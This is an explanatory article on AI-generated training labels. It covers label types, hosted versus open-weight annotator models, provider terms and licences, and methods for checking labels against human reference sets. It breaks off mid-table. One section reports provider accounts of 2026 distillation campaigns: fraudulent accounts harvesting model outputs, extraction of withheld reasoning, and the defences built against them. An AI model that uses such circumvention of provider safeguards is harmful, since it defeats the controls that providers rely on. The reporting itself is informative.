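# Using AI models to generate training data: combining hosted API models with locally run open models, and tracing where the labels came from

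## What model-made training labels are and how they came into use

Machine-learning models that sort, score or write text usually learn from labelled examples, which are inputs paired with the desired outputs. People supplied those outputs for most of the field's history, but other AI models now supply a large share of them. A large language model, called the *annotator model*, reads a text and returns a category, a score or a complete answer. These labels are called *synthetic annotation*, and the model that trains on them is the *student model*.

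### How a model learns from labels

Suppose a company has 100,000 customer-support messages and wants to know which ones report a safety problem (the figures here are invented). A message about a charger that melted its casing should be labeled yes, and a complaint about a late refund should be labeled no. To handle future messages, the company wants a small classifier, a cheap model that only sorts text into categories. The classifier needs examples to learn from, so the company has a large language model label all 100,000 messages. Each message takes 600 input tokens, including instructions, and 20 output tokens. (A token is the unit of text that models process and providers bill for, about three quarters of an English word.) The job takes 60 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens in total.

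Training then works by penalty. The classifier turns a message into a list of numbers *x*, multiplies each by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into a probability of "yes" between 0 and 1. In the simplest case, logistic regression, the formula is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·x)),

where β is the list of weights. If the label is yes, the penalty is −log p; if it is no, −log(1 − p). For a message labelled yes, a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3. An optimisation routine shifts the weights slightly in whichever direction lowers the penalty, and goes through the whole set of messages this way, usually several times.

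The training loop doesn't check whether the label is correct. If the annotator model marked the melted charger "no", training penalizes the classifier for any probability it assigns to "yes" and adjusts its weights to reduce that probability.

The annotator model computes its label with similar arithmetic on a much larger scale. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, describe a language model as a kind of expanded logistic regression that computes thousands of features from the text so far and converts them into a probability for every possible next token. A prompt such as "classify the student's goal as specific or vague" turns labelling into text completion. The model outputs the most likely continuation, which they warn may not be the correct label.

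### What an annotator model can supply

The yes or no on a support message is a **class label**, one choice from a fixed set, and the student that learns from it is normally a classifier. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes an experiment by Horych in which three language models independently labelled 48,330 texts for media bias, and a majority vote settled each label. Classifiers trained on those labels performed as well as classifiers trained on human labels. On several measures they also beat the individual language models, even though they had learned only from those models' labels. The voting probably explains part of this, because a mistake that only one of the three models makes never reaches the training set.

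For open-ended tasks, the annotator model supplies a **written answer**, such as a full reply to a customer who asks how to reset a router. The student is usually a general language model already trained on a large amount of text. It goes through *supervised fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller, more targeted set of examples. The same penalty as before is applied token by token, so the student learns to give each next word of the example answer a higher probability. The Allen Institute for AI used this method heavily for the open models it documented in *Olmo 3* (2025). For Python programming problems, it generated up to 16 solutions per problem with QwQ-32B, a model anyone can download, and kept those that passed test cases written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

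*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The outputs can be class labels or written answers. Some forms of distillation use the stronger model's full table of probabilities, but a project that receives only text from that model can't use those forms.

A **preference** is a judgement that one of two answers to the same prompt is better. Preference training, commonly done with direct preference optimisation (DPO), teaches the student to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The judgement can come from a judge model that reads and scores both answers, or it can be assigned without reading them. For some of its pairs, the Olmo team took the reply of a large model (Qwen3 32B) as preferred and the reply of a much smaller one (Qwen3 0.6B) as rejected.

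The team also tried to improve its judged pairs by upgrading the judge and the models that wrote the answers, but saw no gain. It guessed that all the answers had become good, which left little contrast between the winner and the loser. When the team deliberately added weak models and always used the worst answer as the rejected one, the student's average benchmark score rose from 55.4 to 57.4. The pairs made without a judge gave 57.6, and combining the two kinds gave 60.4. The final set of pairs covered about 260,000 prompts. The student learns from the difference between two answers, so a better annotator does not necessarily produce a better preference set.

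A **quality score** rates a text as training material, for example from 0 for a page of spam to 5 for a clear explanation of photosynthesis. Developers use the score to choose which texts enter the student's training set, a step called data selection, but they don't train the student on the score itself. *propella-1* (2026) describes a family of small open models built for this work, which rate documents on many properties at once. They have annotated more than three billion documents, at 27 documents per second on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor.

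### Hosted models and open-weight models

Annotator models are available in two ways. A *hosted API model* runs on its provider's servers. The customer uses a program to send it text over the internet through an interface (the API) and pays by the token. An *open-weight model* has parameters that anyone can download, so users can run it on their own or rented hardware.

The strongest models are generally available only through hosted APIs. Hosted models are also more convenient, since a project can start labelling within minutes without renting machines or configuring software.

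However, the customer does not control a hosted model. Fang and colleagues point out that hosted models may change without notice and that older versions may disappear, so a team that labelled half of its messages in March may be unable to label the rest with the same model in September. Downloaded weights do not change, although small differences in prompts, settings and computing environment can still alter the labels from either kind of model. Local models can also protect privacy, because support messages contain names, addresses and order histories, and with a local model they need not leave the company's own machines.

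Hosted and local models also differ in marginal cost, the price of one more label. Providers of hosted models charge for every token, while labeling another thousand messages on a machine already in place adds little cost. Liu and Hou (2026), in *Aggregating Crowd of LLMs for Cost-Effective Data Annotation*, had twelve open models, each with fewer than 10 billion parameters, label 12,277 sentence segments from research papers, and combined their labels statistically. The combined labels approached the accuracy of GPT-4 at about 3% of the cost. However, GPT-4's labels served as the correct answers on that dataset, so the accuracy figure shows how closely small models can match GPT-4, not how often any of the models was right.

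Some jobs need a more capable model than others. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, used open models of different sizes to rewrite web pages as mathematics problems, then trained identical student models on the results. The students averaged 15.31 on a set of benchmarks when a 1-billion-parameter model had done the rewriting, and 14.76 when a 27-billion-parameter model had. With a more complicated prompt that asked for planning first, a 4-billion-parameter model did better than the 1-billion one. A large model therefore has no advantage for simple rewriting, but that finding does not apply to subtle judgements, such as whether a customer is describing a hazard.

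Many projects use both hosted and open-weight models. The Olmo team took long worked reasoning from the open-weight models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and examples of search-tool use from the hosted models GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5. For *It's All Training* (2026), the French company PleIAs and its academic partners first distilled examples from a frontier model to fine-tune two smaller models, one to write questions and one to write reasoned answers. These cheaper models then wrote most of the text, almost 80 billion tokens grounded mainly in Wikipedia articles.

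### Early history, 2022 to 2024

The practice took its present form within about eighteen months. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, December 2022) started from 175 tasks written by people. The researchers showed GPT-3, then available through OpenAI's API, eight instructions at a time, six written by people and two from its own earlier output, and prompted it for new ones. GPT-3 then wrote inputs and answers for them, and a filter removed near-duplicates and malformed items. The process produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked instances. When one of the researchers checked 200 of them, only 54% were valid in every respect.

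They fine-tuned GPT-3 on this faulty data anyway. On 119 unfamiliar tasks, its score for overlap with reference answers rose from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an OpenAI model trained on human annotations. The original GPT-3 tended to produce irrelevant, repetitive text and to run on too long, so much of what it had to learn was the form of an answer. Wrong answers could help with that because they can still have the right form. A wrong yes-or-no label on a support message doesn't help in this way.

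In *Self-Instruct*, the same model served as annotator and student. Three months later, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) used a different model for each role. The researchers paid OpenAI less than $500 for 52,000 examples written by text-davinci-003, a stronger hosted model, then fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them in three hours for less than $100. In blind comparisons, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89. The test was small and the judges were five of the researchers, but the project attracted notice because a university group had copied much of the visible behaviour of a commercial product for about $600. Alpaca's answers were also short, like those of text-davinci-003. OpenAI's terms prohibited using its outputs to develop competing models, which was one reason the group restricted Alpaca to academic research.

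In the same month, *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared class labels from gpt-3.5-turbo with those from paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Both labelled 6,183 tweets and news articles using the same written instructions, and research assistants' labels served as the standard. The model was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average, and each label cost less than $0.003, roughly a thirtieth of the workers' price. The comparison makes the model look somewhat better than it is, because crowd workers are a weak baseline. When judging whether a text was relevant, the model was between 59% and 83% accurate, depending on the dataset. Two runs at a low-randomness setting agreed on 97% of labels, compared with 79% for two trained people, but this doesn't show that the labels were correct, because a model can repeat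 the same mistake.

FineWeb-Edu, which Hugging Face described in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), showed how to use a modest number of model-made scores to rate a very large body of text. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model, rated 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The researchers then trained a very small model on 410,000 of those ratings and tested it on the other 50,000. It scored 82% at picking out pages rated 3 or higher, on a measure that combines missed pages and false alarms. Here too, the score measures agreement with the larger model's ratings, not with teachers' judgments.

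Running the small model over all 15 trillion tokens of web text took 6,000 hours of H100 time and left 1.3 trillion tokens. A student model trained on the selected text scored 37% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, compared with 33% for one trained on the unselected text. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the student trained on selected text scored 57% and the other scored 46%. These results are better evidence than the 82% because the selection was meant to improve the student model, and they measure that directly. In the support-message job, too, a large model labels a sample once and a small model handles everything after.

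### Use in 2025 and 2026

In 2026, Niklaus and colleagues called synthetic data "a standard component in training large language models". They cite Nemotron-CC, an NVIDIA dataset for which a model rephrased two trillion tokens of web text. *It's All Training* lists recent releases from MiniMax, Kimi and NVIDIA among the many that rely on such rephrasing. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports how NVIDIA's developers tested the effect of synthetic questions and answers on the model family. Adding them to a training run raised the score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, from 30.8 to 41.9, but barely changed average mathematics scores. The questions imitated the training portions of public question sets, so part of the gain may come from practice with the format.

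Researchers outside AI also use model-made labels, often to compute statistics rather than to train models. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reviews 93 computational social science papers relevant to using language models for annotation. Only 8 argue against it, and a large fraction recommend it without rigorous validation of the model.

These are only the documented cases, and they may understate how common the practice is, since a developer can depend on synthetic annotation without running an annotator model. For example, the Italian project behind *EngGPT2* (2026) trained on a ready-made NVIDIA dataset whose questions and answers came from Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. Anyone who distributes a model trained on that dataset becomes subject to requirements from the Qwen and DeepSeek licences.

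## Checking whether the outputs may be used for training

A company that uses a hosted model to label its support messages needs the right to send the messages to the model's provider and the right to train its classifier on the model's answers. If it runs an open-weight model on its own machines, it needs only the second right, and the model's licence applies instead of a provider's terms of service. The licence is usually less restrictive than those terms.

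### Sending the source text to a provider

The support messages contain customers' personal details, and some of those customers may be businesses whose contracts forbid the company to share correspondence. OpenAI's Services Agreement requires the company to promise that it has every right and permission it needs to submit the messages, so the company has to read its own privacy notice and contracts before it reads the provider's. The agreement also bars health information covered by the US privacy law HIPAA, unless the company has signed a separate healthcare addendum. This restriction matters for a hospital's help desk, though a charger maker rarely holds such records.

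OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promise that, by default, they won't train their models on the text of paying business customers. That promise doesn't cover how long a provider keeps the text or who can read it.

With Google, the answer depends on billing. Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), Google may use anything sent through the free quota to improve its products and machine-learning technology, and human reviewers may read it after Google has disconnected it from the sender's account. Google warns free users not to submit sensitive, confidential or personal information. On the paid service it doesn't use prompts or answers for improvement, though it logs both for a limited period to catch violations of its use policy. API access counts as paid only when it runs through a project with an active billing account. A developer who tries out the labelling prompt on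 200 real messages before anyone has set up billing has therefore given away the very text the company meant to protect. (In the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, Google applies the paid data rules to free use as well.)

OpenAI's enterprise privacy terms, as archived by the terms-tracking service ConductAtlas, allow OpenAI to run any business data through automated classifiers and safety tools. Human review is more limited and depends on the service. When the agreement ends, OpenAI deletes the customer's content within 30 days, unless the law requires OpenAI to keep it or the content broke OpenAI's rules.

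Some customers negotiate *zero data retention*, a promise that the provider won't store their inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* make an exception for any model the company designates a "Covered Model", whose inputs and outputs it may retain and review for safety. This applies even when the customer uses the model through a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock, where Anthropic ordinarily has no access to customers' data. A legal department that has approved one Claude model for confidential text therefore can't assume that its approval covers a later one.

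If no provider's terms are suitable, the company can remove names and addresses before it sends anything. This should have little effect on the labels here, since the owner's identity has no bearing on whether a charger melted. Redaction works less well when the identifying details are the substance of the message, as in a complaint about a named employee, so those messages are better labelled locally.

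### Training the student on a hosted model's answers

OpenAI and Anthropic assign their rights in the outputs to the customer, and Google doesn't claim ownership. However, the same agreements restrict what the customer may do with the outputs.

OpenAI forbids customers to use outputs to "develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services", except under what it calls a *Permitted Exception*. In OpenAI's older business terms the exception was part of the ban itself. It now sits among the definitions at the end of the agreement, where a hurried reader could miss it, and it covers two uses:

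- Customers may fine-tune OpenAI's own models through OpenAI's services.
- They may build models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", such as classifiers, if they don't distribute those models or make them commercially available to third parties.

The definition appears to be current. The wording is identical in the standard agreement of May 2025 and in OpenAI's version for US government customers, approved on April 30, 2026. The present standard agreement took effect on January 1, 2026, and ConductAtlas had recorded no substantive change to it by October 21.

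The hazard classifier therefore falls inside the exception as long as it stays in the company. If the company publishes the classifier or sells it to other electronics firms, the exception no longer applies. The classifier may still be allowed, because the ban covers only models that compete with OpenAI's products. The agreement doesn't define "compete", so it is unclear whether a small detector of dangerous chargers competes with a general model that could do the same job. A company with money at stake should ask OpenAI.

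The word "develop" also covers more than "train on". Suppose a developer has an OpenAI model score web pages, trains a small classifier on the scores, and uses that classifier to choose the training text for a commercial chatbot. The classifier on its own fits the exception. The chatbot isn't trained on text written by OpenAI's model, but the developer has used the model's outputs to develop it, so a cautious lawyer would say the ban applies. The same reasoning applies to a judge model's preferences between two answers.

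Anthropic's commercial terms are broader. Customers may not use its services to "build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", unless Anthropic expressly approves. Suppose the company trains no model but has Claude label complaints and sells the results to other manufacturers as a monitoring service. OpenAI's ban wouldn't apply, but under Anthropic's clause the monitoring service might itself be a competing product. ConductAtlas' *Use Restrictions and Competing Products* points out that the agreement doesn't define that term. The clause also covers more products whenever Anthropic enters a new line of business, even if the contract doesn't change. The terms have no general exception for classifiers. They exempt customers who train models through Anthropic's own fine-tuning service, but only for their use of that service.

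Google bars customers from using the Gemini API to develop models that compete with "the Services", and gives the API itself and Google AI Studio as examples. Both are platforms for general-purpose models, so a hazard classifier seems unlikely to compete with them.

| Provider | Hazard classifier, kept in-house | Hazard classifier, sold | General chatbot, sold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Allowed by the Permitted Exception | Depends on whether it competes | Forbidden |
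| Anthropic | Probably allowed, but no clause confirms it | Depends on whether it competes | Forbidden without approval |
| Google | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Forbidden |

Google also prohibits customers from training on "Grounded Results", which are answers that Gemini composes with the help of Google Search, whether or not the trained model competes with Google. If the annotator model used that feature to look up product recalls while labelling the messages, the company couldn't train on the labels, even for a classifier used only internally.

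A harder case is a student model that writes replies to customers who need to reset a router. The main part of OpenAI's exception doesn't cover it because it isn't a classifier. It is a chatbot, like the products the providers sell, but it only handles one company's routers, so it's arguable whether it competes with them. The company could avoid that question by fine-tuning an OpenAI model inside OpenAI's own service, or by using an open-weight model to write the example answers.

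If a customer wrongly assumes that its use is allowed, OpenAI can suspend it and can ask a court to stop the unauthorised use instead of going to arbitration. Normally neither side owes the other indirect damages such as lost profits, but a customer that breaches the restrictions loses that protection. Its total liability is still capped at twelve months' fees, which is very little for a small labelling job. But the cap doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and knowingly breaking the ban on training a rival model might well count as wilful.

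Customers also can't expect much protection against other people's claims. Under its *Service terms* (2026), OpenAI agrees to protect API customers if an output infringes someone's intellectual property, unless the customer modified the output, combined it with products from elsewhere or had no right to the input. A training set that filters and merges several models' answers will almost certainly fall under one of these exceptions. This matters for long written answers but hardly at all for yes-or-no labels, which can't infringe anyone's copyright.

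### What open-weight licences require

The simplest open-weight licences cover only the weights. The MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell the licensed work, provided that copies keep the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 adds a patent licence and requirements such as marking changed files. Neither restricts what users do with a model's outputs. A classifier trained on such a model's labels contains none of its weights, so the company can sell the classifier, or a general chatbot trained the same way, without owing the model's developer anything. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence in 2025 and expressly allowed users to distil it. A fine-tuned version of the downloaded model is a modified copy, however, so anyone who distributes it has to include the notices.

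Meta's Llama licences attach conditions to outputs. Since Llama 3.1 (July 2024), anyone who trains a model on Llama's outputs and then distributes it must put "Llama" at the start of its name. A company that keeps its hazard classifier in-house can ignore this, but the required name is a problem for one that sells it. The earlier licences, for Llama 2 and Llama 3, were stricter and forbade using outputs to improve any other large language model. Llama 3 came out only three months before Llama 3.1, so labels generated within a few months of each other can carry quite different terms.

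Licences can also differ by size within one model family. Alibaba released the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 under Apache 2.0, but released the 72-billion-parameter version under its own licence, which requires anyone who distributes a model trained on the outputs to display "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen". A team that starts with the small model and later uses the large one for difficult messages becomes subject to Alibaba's licence, probably without noticing. A record that contains only "Qwen2.5" doesn't show which licence applies.

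### Restrictions on models and datasets that change hands

Many open-weight models were trained on hosted models' answers. If a company labels its messages with such a model, does the hosted provider's ban on using its outputs for training also apply to those labels?

If a developer trained an open model on a hosted provider's outputs, the provider's contract terms probably don't bind a company that merely downloaded the model. Those terms bind the customers who accepted them, and the company accepted only the model's own licence. However, the developer can't grant rights it never had. If the provider could show a right that doesn't depend on the contract, such as a trade secret, a permissive licence from the developer wouldn't extinguish it. The company's legal position would then depend on facts about the model's training that it has no way to check.

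A company that holds an account with the provider has to be more careful. Anthropic's clause also forbids customers to support anyone else's attempt to build a competing product. A customer that passes Claude's labels to a partner it knows is training a chatbot may be in breach, even if it trains nothing itself. It is less clear whether the restrictions still bind former customers. OpenAI's agreement lists the clauses that remain in force after it ends, and the restrictions on outputs aren't among them. A former customer could argue that it is free to train on old outputs, but OpenAI could reply that ending an agreement doesn't cancel obligations that had already arisen under it.

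When a dataset is published, the restriction usually reaches later users through a new licence. Stanford, for example, released the Alpaca data for non-commercial use only. Someone who downloads it today has no contract with OpenAI but still has to take Stanford's licence into account. The conditions on the NVIDIA dataset used for EngGPT2 reach later users in the same way.

Someone may publish a dataset under a permissive licence even though a hosted provider's terms forbade it. The provider would then have a claim against the publisher, and anyone who downloaded the dataset would be relying on a permission the publisher may not have had the right to give. Buyers of model-generated data should therefore ask which models produced it and on what terms, and should not accept an answer as vague as "various LLMs".

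### The distillation disputes of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accusations against named developers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) alleged that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in order to improve their own models. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had high confidence in these attributions and described the kinds of evidence behind them, but the post doesn't include the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attributions.

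Some of the alleged work was ordinary synthetic annotation. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide to steer another model's training. Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic itself calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method", but objects to who did it, with what accounts and for what purpose.

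The number of requests doesn't distinguish an honest labelling job from an attack. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges are not far from the 100,000 in the support-message job. Anthropic lists heavy volume in a few areas and highly repetitive prompts among the signs of an attack, and any labelling job has both. An honest project can reduce the risk of a mistaken ban by using one account in its own name and describing the job to the provider beforehand.

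The US government also became involved, with a White House memorandum in April and an advisory from federal agencies in September. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) cites the memorandum as one sign that American officials and companies regard distillation as a serious threat. Sokhansanj argues that policymakers should establish how much distillation adds to the threat before they lock in new restrictions. The point is fair, since most of the published figures are counts of exchanges, which don't measure how much the resulting models improved.

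On September 30, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reported an operation, first seen in early July, to extract its models' *protected reasoning*. Protected reasoning is the working that a model produces before its answer and that OpenAI withholds from users. OpenAI linked a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence for the link.

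A measurement published by Anthropic helps explain why a model's reasoning is guarded more closely than its answers. According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. A student trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. The gap is large, but the second score shows that a student can still learn a lot from summaries alone.

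In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated that its new defences had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 percent. Anthropic called the evidence early, and the figure is its own estimate of activity that distillers try to hide. 许 reports that Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts and turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. On November 20, OpenAI published *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which presents distillation as a safety issue and describes a mix of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement.

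These defences also affect legitimate customers. Anthropic puts the false-alarm rate of its filter against reasoning extraction below 0.1%, which would mean fewer than 100 wrongly blocked requests in a job of 100,000. Since September 24 it has charged for blocked requests. A job that asks only for a yes or no should rarely set off the filter. Projects that want worked reasoning as training data are affected more, because the leading hosted models no longer supply it in full. Those projects have to use open-weight models such as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, as the Olmo team did. In February Anthropic also mentioned work on making its outputs less useful for illicit distillation, which is a possibility to consider when checking label quality.

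### Copyright, contract and the charge of inconsistency

The providers' position would be stronger if they owned a copyright in the outputs, but in the United States they very likely don't. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that a copyrighted work needs a human author. A yes-or-no label would be too short to protect even if a person had written it. A long answer might contain some protected material, such as a passage repeated from the user's own writing, but the provider wouldn't own that part. Other countries may differ. British copyright law, for example, has long had a provision for computer-generated works with no human author.

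Under its agreement, OpenAI assigns to the customer all its rights in the output, "if any", so the customer would hold any copyright a court might find there. OpenAI still has the customer's promise not to use the output in certain ways, but such a promise normally binds only those who made it. It therefore matters a great deal how a dataset reached a project.

Courts have also disagreed about how far a contract can restrict uses that copyright law allows. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a US appeals court enforced a licence that restricted the use of telephone listings, although copyright did not protect the listings. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California dismissed claims over the copying of public posts, partly because X was trying to use its terms to create its own private copyright system. An agreement that a paying customer has accepted looks more like the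 licence in *ProCD*, so a company that plans to sell its student model would be unwise to rely on *X Corp.*

Critics also accuse OpenAI, Anthropic and Google of inconsistency, because they trained their models on vast amounts of text without its authors' consent but object when others train on their models' text. The companies reply that training on published text is *fair use*, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge accepted that argument for books Anthropic had bought, but not for the pirated copies it had kept, and Anthropic later settled the case for $1.5 billion. Anthropic defends its objection to distillation by saying that the accused companies broke terms of service and used fraudulent accounts, and that distilled models lack the originals' safeguards.

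The point about terms has some force, because a person who reads an essay on a public website usually hasn't signed anything. But many websites publish terms that forbid automated copying, and AI developers haven't always treated those as binding. The fair use argument doesn't help the providers much either. If training on a copyrighted book can be lawful without the author's consent, it is hard to see why training on uncopyrighted model output should be worse, except that a distilled model may compete directly with its source.

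The safety argument doesn't depend on who owns the text. Anthropic is concerned that distillers can copy dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity without building comparable safeguards. That is a serious reason to restrict copying a frontier model's abilities, but it is irrelevant to whether a company may train a classifier on yes-or-no labels about melted chargers.

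## Testing candidate models against human labels

Even with permission to train on a model's labels, the company with 100,000 support messages needs to check that the labels are correct. It can have people carefully label a sample of the messages, called a *reference set*, then run several models on the same sample and count how often each one agrees with the people. Published rankings are a poor substitute because the best model varies from task to task.

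### Building the reference set

Testing starts with a written definition of each label. The phrase "reports a safety problem" doesn't settle whether to include a charger that gets rather warm, or a customer who asks whether the charger could catch fire. A person who is unsure can ask a colleague, but a model has only the written instructions and will return some label for every case they leave open.

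Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, measured how much the definitions matter. Three research assistants labelled a small sample separately, discussed their disagreements and rewrote the definitions, repeating this until they agreed well on a fresh sample before any discussion. When they sorted turns in customer-service chats by intent, their agreement rose from 0.13 to 0.61 on Cohen's kappa (defined below), where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Across six tasks, GPT-4o's agreement with the assistants was 0.1 to 0.5 higher with the refined definitions than with definitions written without revision. This somewhat overstates the benefit of refinement, because the assistants used the refined definitions to make the reference labels.

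The company then draws messages at random from all 100,000. If one message in ten reports a hazard, 300 random messages will include only about 30 hazard reports. Fang and colleagues recommend aiming for balance between the labels, which here would mean adding messages that a keyword search flags as probable hazards. The company would then need to weight its results to match the real proportions of the labels. It would also need to keep the random messages, since a keyword search misses hazards that customers describe in unusual words.

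At least two people should label every message without seeing each other's answers. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) describes a good routine, in which two experienced annotators labelled 924 sentences from German restaurant reviews in five batches. After each batch, they measured their agreement, discussed the differences and tightened the guidelines. Working in batches lets annotators correct misunderstandings before they label the remaining sentences. In another part of the study, two students misread the guidelines and marked every aspect that a sentence didn't mention as "neutral". Two people who shared that misreading would agree and both be wrong, so high agreement doesn't prove that labels are correct.

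When the annotators disagree, they can discuss the label or let a third person decide, and the project should keep the original labels next to the final ones. If people who understand the definitions still can't agree on how to label many of the messages, the company should expect less of the models too.

Some projects save time by having a strong model draft the reference labels for people to correct. Fang and colleagues allow this, ideally with a model that isn't being tested. A tired reviewer may accept a plausible but wrong label, which would inflate the scores of the drafting model and any model that makes similar mistakes.

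Before testing any model, the company should decide what level of agreement would be good enough and hold back part of the reference set, because labelled examples that someone has used to fix a prompt can't show how well it works on new text. Inspecting errors is still worthwhile. In one case from Fang and colleagues, a model rated how specific students' study goals were, and its first prompt gave poor agreement on ten conversations. The model scored the goals too high in all seven disagreements, and its written explanations showed that it was also giving credit for goals being measurable and actionable. Revising the prompt raised agreement from 0.22 to 0.89 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa.

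They suggest splitting the labelled data three ways: 10–20% for writing prompts, 40–60% for choosing among finished candidates, and 20–30% for measuring the chosen candidate once. With 1,000 messages, the company might use 150, 550 and 300. If two people each label every message, at a minute per message, each will work about 17 hours.

The last subset is necessary because of the *winner's curse*. Suppose nine models all have a true accuracy of 85%. If their errors are independent, the best of them will score about 88% on a test of 300 messages by luck. *Magic Words or Methodical Work?* (McLaren, Cross and colleagues, 2026) points to a simpler option of giving the model the same instructions the human labelers had and never tuning them. That removes the luck in choosing a prompt, but the chosen model's score can still be inflated by luck.

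### Measures of agreement, and when they mislead

Suppose a model labels 300 reference messages as follows:

| | Model: hazard | Model: no hazard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People: hazard | 21 | 9 |
| People: no hazard | 36 | 234 |

**Accuracy** is the share of labels that match, here (21 + 234) / 300 = 85%. It is misleading when one label is rare. A program that answered "no hazard" to every message would score 90% but miss every hazard.

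The model's **precision**, the share of its hazard labels that are right, is 37% (21 of 57). Its **recall**, the share of real hazards that it found, is 70% (21 of 30). Either is easy to raise by lowering the other. For example, a model that flags only one message, about a charger in flames, has perfect precision, and a model that flags everything has perfect recall.

**F1** combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.48 here. It counts missed hazards and false alarms equally, but a company worried about fires should count missed hazards as worse. F1 also depends on how common hazards are. Flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.18 when a tenth of messages report hazards and 0.67 when half do. With several labels, researchers often report *macro F1*, the unweighted average of each label's F1, so that a label with five examples counts as much as one with 500.

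**Cohen's kappa** subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected if the two sets of labels had nothing to do with each other. The people said "hazard" for 10% of messages and the model for 19%, so P_e = 0.10 × 0.19 + 0.90 × 0.81 = 0.748, and κ = (0.85 − 0.748) / 0.252 = 0.40. The program that always answers "no hazard" gets 0. The same formula measures agreement between two people.

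Kappa also depends on the share of messages that report hazards. If half of the 300 messages reported hazards, and the model still caught 70% of those and raised false alarms at the same rate, its accuracy would fall to 78% but its kappa would rise to 0.57. A kappa pass mark that suits one dataset may therefore not suit another. Cheng and colleagues aim for at least 0.5, which is a reasonable convention. The four counts in the table are more informative than any of these scores, which can all be calculated from them.

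All of these measures treat the people's labels as correct. Cheng and colleagues work out what happens when they aren't. With two labels and people who err at random on a share *e* of messages, a model's measured accuracy R relates to its true accuracy T by

R = (1 − 2e)T + e + J,

where J is the extra agreement that arises when the model and the people tend to give the same label, including the same wrong label. If people are wrong on 5% of messages and a model on 10%, and their errors are unrelated, the model's measured accuracy is 86%, lower than its true 90%. If the model makes all of the people's mistakes plus some of its own, the measured figure is 95%.

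Unreliable human labels can make models look worse than they are, but they can also make them look better, and this probably happens in practice. On the chat-intent task, assistants who had helped write the guidelines agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.61, while assistants who had only received the guidelines reached 0.23. Most of the models agreed better with the less reliable group.

### How many messages to label

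The 95% margin of error for an accuracy p measured on n random messages is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For 85% accuracy on 300 messages, the margin is about 4 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 89%. With 100 messages, the margin is about 7 points. Reducing it from 4 points to 2 takes 1,200 messages.

Recall is much harder to measure because only the hazards count toward it. With 30 hazards and a recall of 70%, the margin of error is about 16 points. Reducing it to 5 points would take more than 300 hazards, and finding that many would take over 3,000 random messages. This is the best reason to add probable hazards to the sample.

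Comparing two models on the same messages is easier than measuring the accuracy of either one, because only the messages that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference between them. Suppose there are 30 such messages out of 300, and model A is right on 18 and model B on 12. A leads by 6 messages, or 2 percentage points. If the models were equally good, each of the 30 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 12 would occur about 36% of the time, so the lead could easily be chance. A split of 21 to 9 would be fairly convincing, because one at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time.

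### How hosted and open-weight models compare

The broadest recent comparison, Hilbig's *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (2026), covers 34 political science tasks, such as detecting incivility in tweets or assigning party manifestos to policy areas. Hilbig gave the same items, usually 500 per task, to five open-weight models running on one MacBook with 32 GB of memory and to four commercial API models to label.

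| Model | Where it ran | Mean F1 | Mean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | API | 0.668 | 0.777 |
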